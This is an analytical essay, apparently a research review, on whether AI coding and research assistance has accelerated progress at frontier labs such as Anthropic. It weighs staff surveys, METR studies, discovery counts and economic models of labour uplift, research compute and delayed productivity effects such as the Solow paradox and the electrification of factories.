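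Low-value code is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic's figure also covers everyone who contributes to its code, including product engineers, who may have gained more than researchers.

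Kwa's uplift estimate includes only help with coding, so it would be higher if AI also speeds up analysis, planning or writing. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Help with coding alone could not plausibly explain the twelvefold average from the October poll, which is far outside the range in the table.

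A similar gap between code and finished work appears outside the labs. Brand describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI increased the number of lines written more than tenfold, but had a much smaller effect on the number of new releases.

### Security flaws and mathematical proofs

Counting discoveries avoids part of this problem, because a discovery is useful however much code it took. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) gathered records of public discoveries in security, mathematics and optimisation, whether or not anyone credited AI with them, and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

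The clearest acceleration was in the number of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The last column compares the 2026 count, scaled up to a full year, with the 2025 count.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 | Yearly pace against 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18 | 11 times |
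| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 | 2.5 times |

Few of the Firefox and Microsoft entries credit AI, so it is unclear how much of their rise AI caused. People may have used AI without recording it, or companies may have searched harder because they feared that attackers had AI too. The flaws also differ in importance. In the first half of 2026, newly catalogued vulnerabilities rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so that gap may narrow.

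In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but no good way to measure it. The number of combinatorics papers posted to arXiv each month nearly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, after averaging 368 in 2025. Because paper counts don't measure discoveries, METR also checked lists of famous open problems. AI had helped to solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which is on mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list. Such lists are too short to show a change of pace. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, for example, averaged just under two solutions a year from 2019 to 2025, so a few extra solutions in one year are suggestive but not conclusive.

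Mathematical results have continued to arrive since August. METR's study listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, with no solution since Grigori Perelman's in 2002 and 2003. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September an unreleased OpenAI model settled another by proving that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the best OpenAI sold at the time, so public results can come from tools that other researchers don't have. It is also harder to say how much of the advance was AI's because of questions about whether the proof drew on outside mathematicians' unpublished work.

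### Seven optimisation records

Optimisation is the closest of METR's three areas to building AI systems. A lab looking for better training methods works much like a contestant trying to beat a speed record. Both change something, measure the result and keep whatever helps. METR collected seven long-running series, and none showed a clear acceleration.

| Series | What improves | Recent record, as of August 2026 |
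|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set accuracy | Regular gains since September 2025; five contributions credited to AI, a fairly small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed portion of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
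| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver for planning and scheduling problems | Yearly gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of similar problems | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year, with no sign of a change |
| Matrix multiplication | Smallest proved exponent for the number of steps | Fell by 0.0024 in all since 2010 |

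The nanoGPT speedrun is the most relevant series because it measures progress in training language models with the hardware and the target held fixed. By one estimate, training time fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. Contestants made little progress between January and August 2025 and then improved the record regularly, which could be a sign of undeclared AI assistance or the usual unevenness of a volunteer contest. The researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had used a great many tokens (units of AI-written text) on the speedrun with little result.

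METR was puzzled that records were not being broken faster, since AI seemed able to break them cheaply. In January 2026, a team led by Mert Yuksekgonul had used a simple model to beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried, at very little cost.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

One of the seven series, on matrix multiplication, then changed completely. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81 steps, and mathematicians have been lowering the exponent since. It reached 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024. Many expected the true minimum to be 2.

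The first AI-assisted improvement to the matrix multiplication exponent came in the same month as METR's study. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that writes and tests algorithms, to get better results from the existing approach. OpenAI's models then found a different approach. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in late September and 2.25, or 9/4, on 2 October, both for complex numbers. Several mathematicians soon re-proved the 9/4 result and extended it to other number systems. By the end of October, Shpilka (2026) had explained it for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

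On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether the items in a list are all different. The networks would end up smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is impossible. There is a formal version of the result in Lean, a proof-checking program.

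Between August and November, the exponent fell by about 0.12, roughly 50 times its total fall from 2010 to 2024. METR's description of the series as flat was accurate when published but out of date within two months. But the change was a one-off jump, because the exponent has reached its minimum and cannot fall further.

The result is also weak evidence about AI research itself. The exponent describes how the number of steps grows for extremely large tables, and Maier notes that the result would not change practical computing, so it does not make models cheaper to train. The work also resembles mathematics more than engineering, because a model can search for a proof and check it without training anything, whereas a nanoGPT contestant has to run an experiment to test each idea. The result therefore fits the acceleration in mathematics better than it fits METR's other six series.

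### Why optimisation lagged

Part of the difference comes from what each measure counts. Every new security flaw adds one to the total, so ten people searching ten programs can add ten at once. A speed record changes only when someone beats the best result, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The same increase in effort should therefore raise the count of flaws more than it improves a speed record.

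METR suggests that people may also have spent much more on finding flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing them. Chess programs and compression prizes attract far less spending, and a lack of effort is a likely explanation for those series. That explanation is less convincing for nanoGPT if Tworek is right about how much people have already spent on it.

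AI research may also be harder for AI than cybersecurity. A program can quickly confirm that an attack works, which makes finding attacks well suited to reinforcement learning. A reader commenting on *Why was cybersecurity automated before AI R&D* adds that finding flaws is a narrow part of security, just as finding slow code is a narrow part of AI research. A model could become excellent at finding slow code without replacing research engineers, who also have to weigh trade-offs and make larger design decisions.

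The size of a speedup also depends on how much the code has already been improved. With each new model, Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold gain. Such gains are possible because nobody had already spent years improving this code, whereas specialists have done so for the nanoGPT record and the systems that train frontier models. When AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, total training time fell by only 1%.

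### Whether labs keep their gains secret

The public records could be flat because the best discoveries are never made public. METR thinks it is quite plausible that labs are finding efficiency improvements at a rising rate and not disclosing them. Labs have announced a few, such as the AlphaEvolve result and OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol ran work that made generating text more than 15% more efficient. Companies choose which successes to publicise, so these examples show that AI contributes to such work but not how often.

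Secrecy explains some of the flat series much better than others. Labs could be keeping faster ways to train language models out of the nanoGPT record for commercial reasons. But they have no such reason to hide a better chess program or a new way to compress Wikipedia, and those series are flat too. The general pattern therefore looks more like a result of limited effort and difficult problems, though secrecy may also play a part for the methods that matter most to AI progress.

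Outside researchers may also have had weaker tools for this work than the labs' own staff. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models, including requests to build the systems that train them. At first, users got no notice when this happened. If those limits also affect smaller projects, public contest results would understate what AI can do for research inside a lab.

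## How much of a speed-up is due to AI rather than compute, money and staff

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. They can still work out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI assistance alone to double the pace of progress, and compare that with evidence of how much faster researchers have become. If the required speed-up is far larger than the evidence supports, either progress has not doubled or another input has also grown.

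### From a doubling to a labour uplift

On a logarithmic scale, growth in effective compute is growth in training compute plus growth in algorithmic efficiency. Let s be the share of past growth that came from efficiency, and suppose that training compute keeps growing as before. If efficiency now improves e times as fast, the overall speed-up is

S = (1 − s) + s × e

A doubling therefore needs an e of 3 when s is 1/2, and of 2.5 when s is 2/3.

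Estimates of past growth suggest these values are reasonable, though perhaps a little low. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as is usually estimated for 2012 to 2023, s is about 0.4 and e must be about 3.5. If it improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's current best guess, s is about 0.6 and e must be about 2.7.

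The next step is from efficiency to labour. A common model is

e = U^α × R^(1−α)

where U is the labour uplift, R is research compute as a multiple of its old trend, and α is the weight of labour in research. If labour and research compute have equal weight and research compute stays on trend, U is e squared. An e of 2.5 then requires an uplift of about 6, and an e of 3 requires 9.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a weight of 0.55 for labour and assumes that efficiency supplies two-thirds of progress. With those values, a fourfold uplift makes efficiency improve 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3 times. Greenblatt considers weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the results depend heavily on which one is used.

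| Weight of labour (α) | Uplift needed if s is 2/3 | Uplift needed if s is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Other published figures fall across the same range. Greenblatt reads the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring an uplift of about 8. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Its staff survey had put the uplift at about 4, so a doubling would take an uplift of about 40, which fits the formula only if labour's weight is below 0.3. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that figure.

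Kwa guessed in July 2026 that overall R&D uplift would reach 2 at a researcher uplift of about 3.5. This agrees with Greenblatt's formula if "overall R&D" means efficiency alone, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2. A researcher uplift of 3.5 would be too low to double all progress, including the part that comes from training compute.

### Why the required uplift rises over time

These figures apply to the moment when progress speeds up. Sustaining the higher speed is harder, because researchers find the easier ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort rose across many industries while output per researcher fell. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

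As AI labs use up ideas, further progress takes more research effort, which labs used to supply by hiring and buying more chips. A lab that makes progress 2.5 times as fast uses up ideas 2.5 times as fast, so its research effort must also grow 2.5 times as fast to sustain that pace.

Suppose a lab once had to double its research effort (labour and research compute combined) every year to keep efficiency improving at a steady rate. In three months at 2.5 times the old pace, it gets through 7.5 months' worth of ideas, 4.5 months' more than usual. Holding that pace then takes 2^(4.5/12), or about 1.3, times as much research effort. If labour has half the weight in research effort and must supply the whole increase, the uplift to labour must rise by a factor of 1.3 squared, from 6.25 to about 10.5. After six months at the same pace, the uplift must be about 18.

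Cotra starts from a range of 4 to 9 and reaches her figure of 10 by this kind of reasoning. In the example, 10 is about right if Anthropic has been at full speed for only a few months, but too low if it has been at full speed since October 2025. The commenter dprkay thought the pace was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026, which would mean that fewer of the available ideas have been used up.

Cotra also compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside the company, with thinking, reading and meetings all ten times as fast. She warns that giving each researcher a team of ten would speed up research less, because ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research tenfold.

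### Whether researchers have sped up that much

The best public estimates of labour uplift are lower. Kwa's method, applied to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, gives an uplift of 1.3 to 4.3, with a central estimate of about 2.5. These figures cover only help with coding and use data from the second quarter of 2026, so the uplift in October was probably higher.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

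This compares two models, so the gain over working without AI must be larger. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 about doubled their output. If that is right and the gains multiply, Fable 5 users would be about 3.6 times as fast as people without AI. But speeding up a script suits AI well, because a computer can measure the result at once. AI probably helps less with choosing research directions and interpreting unclear results. The pilot therefore suggests that AI speeds up the whole job by a factor of less than 3.6, although Anthropic's staff had better models than Fable 5 by October.

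With Greenblatt's values and no extra research compute, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, and an uplift of 4.3, the top of the range, makes it 1.8 times as fast. The only evidence for an uplift of 10 or more is Anthropic's informal staff poll. So if Anthropic's pace really has doubled, faster researchers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Research compute that grows with labour

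Tadepalli points out that faster researchers give a lab reason to buy more research chips, so a smaller uplift could also explain a doubling.

In Greenblatt's formula, the value of an extra chip depends on how much research labour there is per chip. If AI makes researchers three times as productive and the lab buys no more chips, the next chip becomes 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as valuable. If the price of chips hasn't changed, the lab should keep buying until the ratio of labour to compute returns to its original level, which takes three times as much research compute. Research output then triples as well, because 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3.

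An uplift of 2.5 to 3 is then enough to double overall progress, instead of 5 to 9. Diminishing returns would still raise the requirement, in the earlier example from 2.5 to about 3.2 after three months and 4.2 after six. Those figures are within the range that Anthropic's code output supports, so Tadepalli's argument makes METR's estimate of the pace easier to believe.

It also reduces the credit due to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli divides the joint gain 55 to 45 between AI and research compute, in line with the two weights. Applied to METR's 80%, this split attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

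METR's public findings don't contradict this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is separate from research compute. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year, which Tadepalli thinks is because Anthropic can buy more. Some of the staff METR interviewed described research as Tadepalli's model would predict. One said researchers could now "spam 10 ideas" to see which worked, and another said ideas and compute were the only remaining limits.

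### How much extra compute would cost

To get the 44% figure, Tadepalli assumes that a lab can always buy more compute at the same price. Tadepalli accepts that this is probably false, because the lab has to outbid other buyers or take chips away from training and paying customers.

Greenblatt's formula shows how much this matters. In the table, the cost of an extra unit of research compute rises by a fixed percentage each time the lab doubles the research compute it uses. The last column is AI's share of the combined gain from labour and research compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

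| Rise in cost with each doubling | Labour uplift needed to double progress | AI's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 to 3.0 | 55% |
| 50% | 3.3 to 4.2 | 72% |
| 100% | 3.6 to 4.7 | 78% |
| 150% | 3.8 to 5.0 | 81% |
| Lab can't get any extra | 5.3 to 7.4 | 100% |

Tadepalli notes that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling (the 150% row). But a rise of only 50% already takes the share from 55% to 72%. If other causes still account for a fifth of the acceleration, AI's share of the whole is then 57%, a majority, as METR estimated. AI therefore caused less than half of the acceleration only if extra compute costs little more than the compute the lab already has.

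Some evidence suggests that labs can get more compute fairly easily. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is held outside the frontier labs, so a lab with enough money can take chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Neither source shows how much more a lab has to pay for those chips.

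Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was too slow to move compute into research. AI would account for 80% of the joint gain only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe because Anthropic constantly reviews how it uses its chips.

A larger weight for labour would also make METR's figure plausible, but labs' spending implies a smaller one. In this kind of model, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget between labour and compute in proportion to their weights. Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on R&D compute, so labour's weight should be below 0.55. A lower weight would reduce the share of the speed-up due to AI and raise the uplift needed if research compute stayed on trend. At a weight of 0.3, the required uplift is over 20, which would make a doubling without extra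 chips almost impossible to believe.

### Whether labour can replace compute

All of these calculations assume that extra labour can, to a moderate degree, make up for scarce compute. Researchers with few chips might design experiments more carefully or test ideas at a smaller scale. But if every worthwhile idea needs a large experiment, researchers who work faster will spend more time waiting for chips.

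Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution, for labour and research compute. They write research effort as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the simpler formula used above. The table shows the uplift needed for a doubling if the two inputs have equal weight.

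| How easily labour replaces compute | Uplift needed, research compute on trend | Uplift needed, research compute rising with labour |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 4.5 to 5.8 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 6.3 to 9 | 2.5 to 3 |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | No uplift is enough | 2.5 to 3 |

When σ is 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the rate of efficiency gains, which would make overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. If both inputs grow together, σ makes no difference, because research effort then grows by the same factor as they do. Tadepalli's route to a doubling is therefore more robust.

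To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how labs responded as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, labs should have shifted strongly towards compute. Their data were 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

Their other model accounted for the growing size of frontier models. Experiments near the frontier use more compute each year, so the price of each one rose faster than wages, even though the price of a single calculation fell. This model gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

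Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption kept the number of frontier experiments a lab could run constant, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. The 2.58 is unreliable because labs bought far more compute as it became cheaper but also had far more money each year, and the data can't separate the two effects.

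Researchers interviewed by Forethought, a research organisation, for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour could save compute by catching subtle bugs, stopping failed experiments early and getting more information from each run. Some expected a small effect and others a very large one. The researchers expected larger gains in small experiments, where most of the effort usually goes into writing the code. How far AI labour can replace compute may therefore depend on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

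AI assistance also uses compute, because the agents that write code and analyse results run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this inference compute as a separate input from experimental compute, and notes that shortages of human labour, experimental compute, data or training compute could each hold back progress. A lab can get a larger labour uplift by running more agents, but the chips they run on are then unavailable for testing what the agents propose.

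Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute an even larger role. In their model, investment in compute produces algorithmic progress. Since compute and METR's time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. The model rules out a feedback loop driven by software alone, so it cannot test whether AI assistance has started one. But it suggests that the share s in the first formula may mislead, because efficiency gains that look separate from compute may depend on it.

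### What grew at the labs

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI. Josh You tracks spending on compute in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and a companion piece, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, tracks sales of AI chips. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) track the revenue that pays for the compute and chips.

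| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure | $433 million in 2023; nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone; about 4-fold a year |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | About 3-fold a year |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | About 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023 |
| Anthropic's yearly revenue rate | $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025; reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026 |
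| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $13 billion in August 2025; over $40 billion in August 2026 |

Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster than OpenAI's and faster than worldwide chip sales, so its share of the world's chips has probably risen. But it started from a smaller base, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic still had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

Fast growth in compute can't by itself explain an acceleration. If Anthropic's research compute grew fourfold every year from 2023 to 2026, it was on the same trend before and after October 2025. Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have risen above that trend, and we can't tell from a three-year average whether it did. The figures also cover all of Anthropic's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, whose demand grew enormously.

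Labs could probably have afforded to raise research compute above its trend. If research used one-third as much compute as training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, a lab could raise research compute to 2.5 to 3 times its trend and keep training on trend by growing their combined compute 5.5-fold to 6-fold in one year, instead of fourfold. If research used as much compute as training, the combined compute would have to grow sevenfold to eightfold. Anthropic's revenue rate grew by a similar amount, about sevenfold, in the first seven months of 2026.

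Headcount is harder to assess. METR saw Anthropic's staffing data, but outsiders have only rough totals. Whitfill and Wu used estimates from the business database PitchBook, which do not separate researchers from sales and operations staff. If a lab had twice as many researchers as its old trend implied, and each new person were as useful as an existing one, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast, using Greenblatt's values. This is an upper limit, because Greenblatt considers extra people much less useful than making existing people faster. An unusual burst of hiring could therefore explain part of Anthropic's speed-up, as two of the researchers METR quoted believed, but not a doubling in the pace of progress.

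Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. A series going back to early 2025 would be more useful, because it could show whether research compute rose above its old trend around the time progress sped up.

### What rose, and what would not have risen without AI

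METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may both be right, because AI's share of a speed-up can mean either how much AI contributed alongside other inputs or how much of the gain would not have happened without it. If a lab bought more research chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, the chips contributed part of the gain, but none of the gain would have happened without AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited the effect of extra research compute to AI for this reason.

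For example, under Greenblatt's values, overall progress would double if labour and research compute both rose to 2.5 times their old trends.

| What changes | Pace that remains | Share of the speed-up lost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance, so the lab doesn't buy the extra chips | 1.0 | 100% |
| No AI assistance, but the lab buys the chips anyway | 1.34 | 66% |
| AI assistance, but no extra chips | 1.44 | 56% |

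The last two shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. No single division of the credit is correct, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what the comparison leaves out.

The first two rows differ in whether Anthropic would have bought the extra research chips without AI assistance. Its income suggests that it would have bought some of them. As Anthropic's models got better at coding, they became more useful to its researchers and attracted paying customers. Those sales would have paid for more chips even if its staff had never used the models, and some of the chips would have gone to research. Better models were a cause of that part of the extra compute, but AI assistance was not. Google DeepMind attributes Gemini 4 Argon's high score to more compute and greater organisational investment, which leaves open whether those increases would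 have happened without AI assistance.

Competition could have had a similar effect, since labs buy chips partly to keep up with one another. AI assistance therefore probably accounts for between 66% and all of the speed-up in the example. Even the lower figure is a majority, which is consistent with METR's conclusion, but it depends on labour and research compute having risen by equal amounts.

The distinction also affects Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration, because Cotra's summary of it excludes speed-ups from "acceleration in compute or other inputs." If AI made researchers faster and this led Anthropic to buy more research chips, the resulting speed-up could be excluded because it came from more compute, or counted because AI caused the increase in compute.

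For policy, how much progress would slow without the extra chips may matter more than whether the speed-up is attributed to AI or to compute. Tadepalli argues that a large role for research compute strengthens the case for rules that limit it, and the AI Futures Project has proposed such caps. In the example, holding research compute to its old trend would remove 56% of the speed-up, even if the lab wanted the extra chips only because of AI assistance.

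## Whether the effect could be large but delayed

AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's code, yet the lab's capability index has continued along a straight line. One explanation is that the tools help little with the work that limits progress. But a new technology can take years to raise measured output, because people have to reorganise their work around it before they gain much. If AI assistance follows that pattern, a large speed-up could still follow the current trend.

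### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for decades while productivity growth slowed, a pattern economists call the Solow paradox. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973, but only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs, including labour and machines, fell from 2.2% a year to 0.3%.

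Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about eight years after Solow's remark. From 1995 to 1998, labour productivity rose 2.4% a year, more than a percentage point faster than in the first half of the decade. Economists later credited information technology with about two-thirds of the late-1990s rise, because companies were using far more of it and the computer industry had become much more efficient.

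The paradox can also be explained without a delay. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several explanations, including the argument that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by its growth rate. Equipment that earns 1% of income and grows 20% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to notice. If its share reaches 5%, the same growth rate adds a full percentage point. On this account, the statistics were accurate, and computers had a small effect in 1987 and a large one ten years later.

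If reorganisation causes the delay, even heavy users of AI may see little gain for years, whereas if the cause is a small share, heavy users gain early and the total moves only when there are enough of them. Issues in Science and Technology supports the small-share explanation for computers, since it found gains in manufacturing industries while the economy-wide figures showed none. An AI lab uses AI heavily, so it resembles one of those industries more than it resembles the whole economy.

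### How factories changed to electric power

The best-known case of a delayed effect is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David compared with the computer in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, only 3% of American homes used electric lighting at the turn of the century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

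Early adopters of electricity gained little because they changed only the source of power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For years afterwards, they usually replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

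Later factories used group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines, and then unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Unit drive removed the need for overhead shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others.

David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that electricity supplied just over 50% of factory power by 1919. Yet TFP in American manufacturing had grown only 0.2% a year since 1909. From 1919 to 1929 it grew 5.3% a year, raising output per unit of input by about two-thirds, while electricity's share of factory power rose to nearly 80%. The gains were delayed mainly because the old factories still worked, so replacing them was unprofitable. Regional utilities also began supplying cheap electricity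 only around 1914 to 1917.

David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to the electric motor. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by raising their hiring standards and keeping workers longer. Several possible causes changed at once, as they did at Anthropic. But economists can compare industries, and those that electrified more also had larger gains in output per unit of capital.

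### The productivity J-curve

The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that optimism about a technology and disappointing productivity figures can both be justified. Their explanation is the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a major new technology also has to train people, rewrite procedures and reorganise teams. Statisticians count the hours this takes as an input but mostly do not count the improved organisation as an output, so measured productivity falls. Later the improved organisation raises sales, and because statisticians never counted it as an investment, measured productivity rises by more than the true gain.

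Suppose a company has 100 staff who each make one unit a year. It buys a new tool, and for two years ten of them do nothing but redesign the work around it. After that, the same 100 staff make 120 units a year.

| Year | Staff making the product | Staff redesigning the work | Units sold | Measured output per person | Output per person if the redesign counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
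| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The tool appears to make the company 10% less productive in year 2, then to raise productivity by a third in year 3, from 0.90 to 1.20. The real improvement is less than 20%, because the company spent 20 person-years to get it. If that investment has to earn 10% a year and loses 10% of its value each year, four of the 20 extra units only cover the required return and the lost value.

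The same arithmetic limits how large a gain a J-curve could hide at an AI lab. Suppose AI multiplies the useful work of each research hour by U, and the lab spends a fraction d of its research time on reorganisation. The work that goes into better models is then U × (1 − d) times what it was. Reorganisation would completely cancel an uplift of 1.25 if it took 20% of research time, which is believable for a year. It would have to take 60% to cancel an uplift of 2.5, and 90% to cancel an uplift of 10. A lab could lose a small gain this way without noticing, but its managers would notice if most research time were going to reorganisation.

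### AI in the productivity figures for 2025 and 2026

American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but this doesn't clearly point to AI. Output per hour outside farming has risen 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle (US Bureau of Labor Statistics [BLS], 2026). The faster period began three years before ChatGPT. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports the same 2.1% growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a year of rapid AI adoption brought no visible change in the growth rate.

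In a May 2026 speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Musalem (2026) applied Solow's remark to AI. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which Musalem heads, put the probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth at 25%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Board, similarly found that AI's effect on total productivity growth was small so far, and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. Most of its analysis dates from June, so it could have missed a more recent change.

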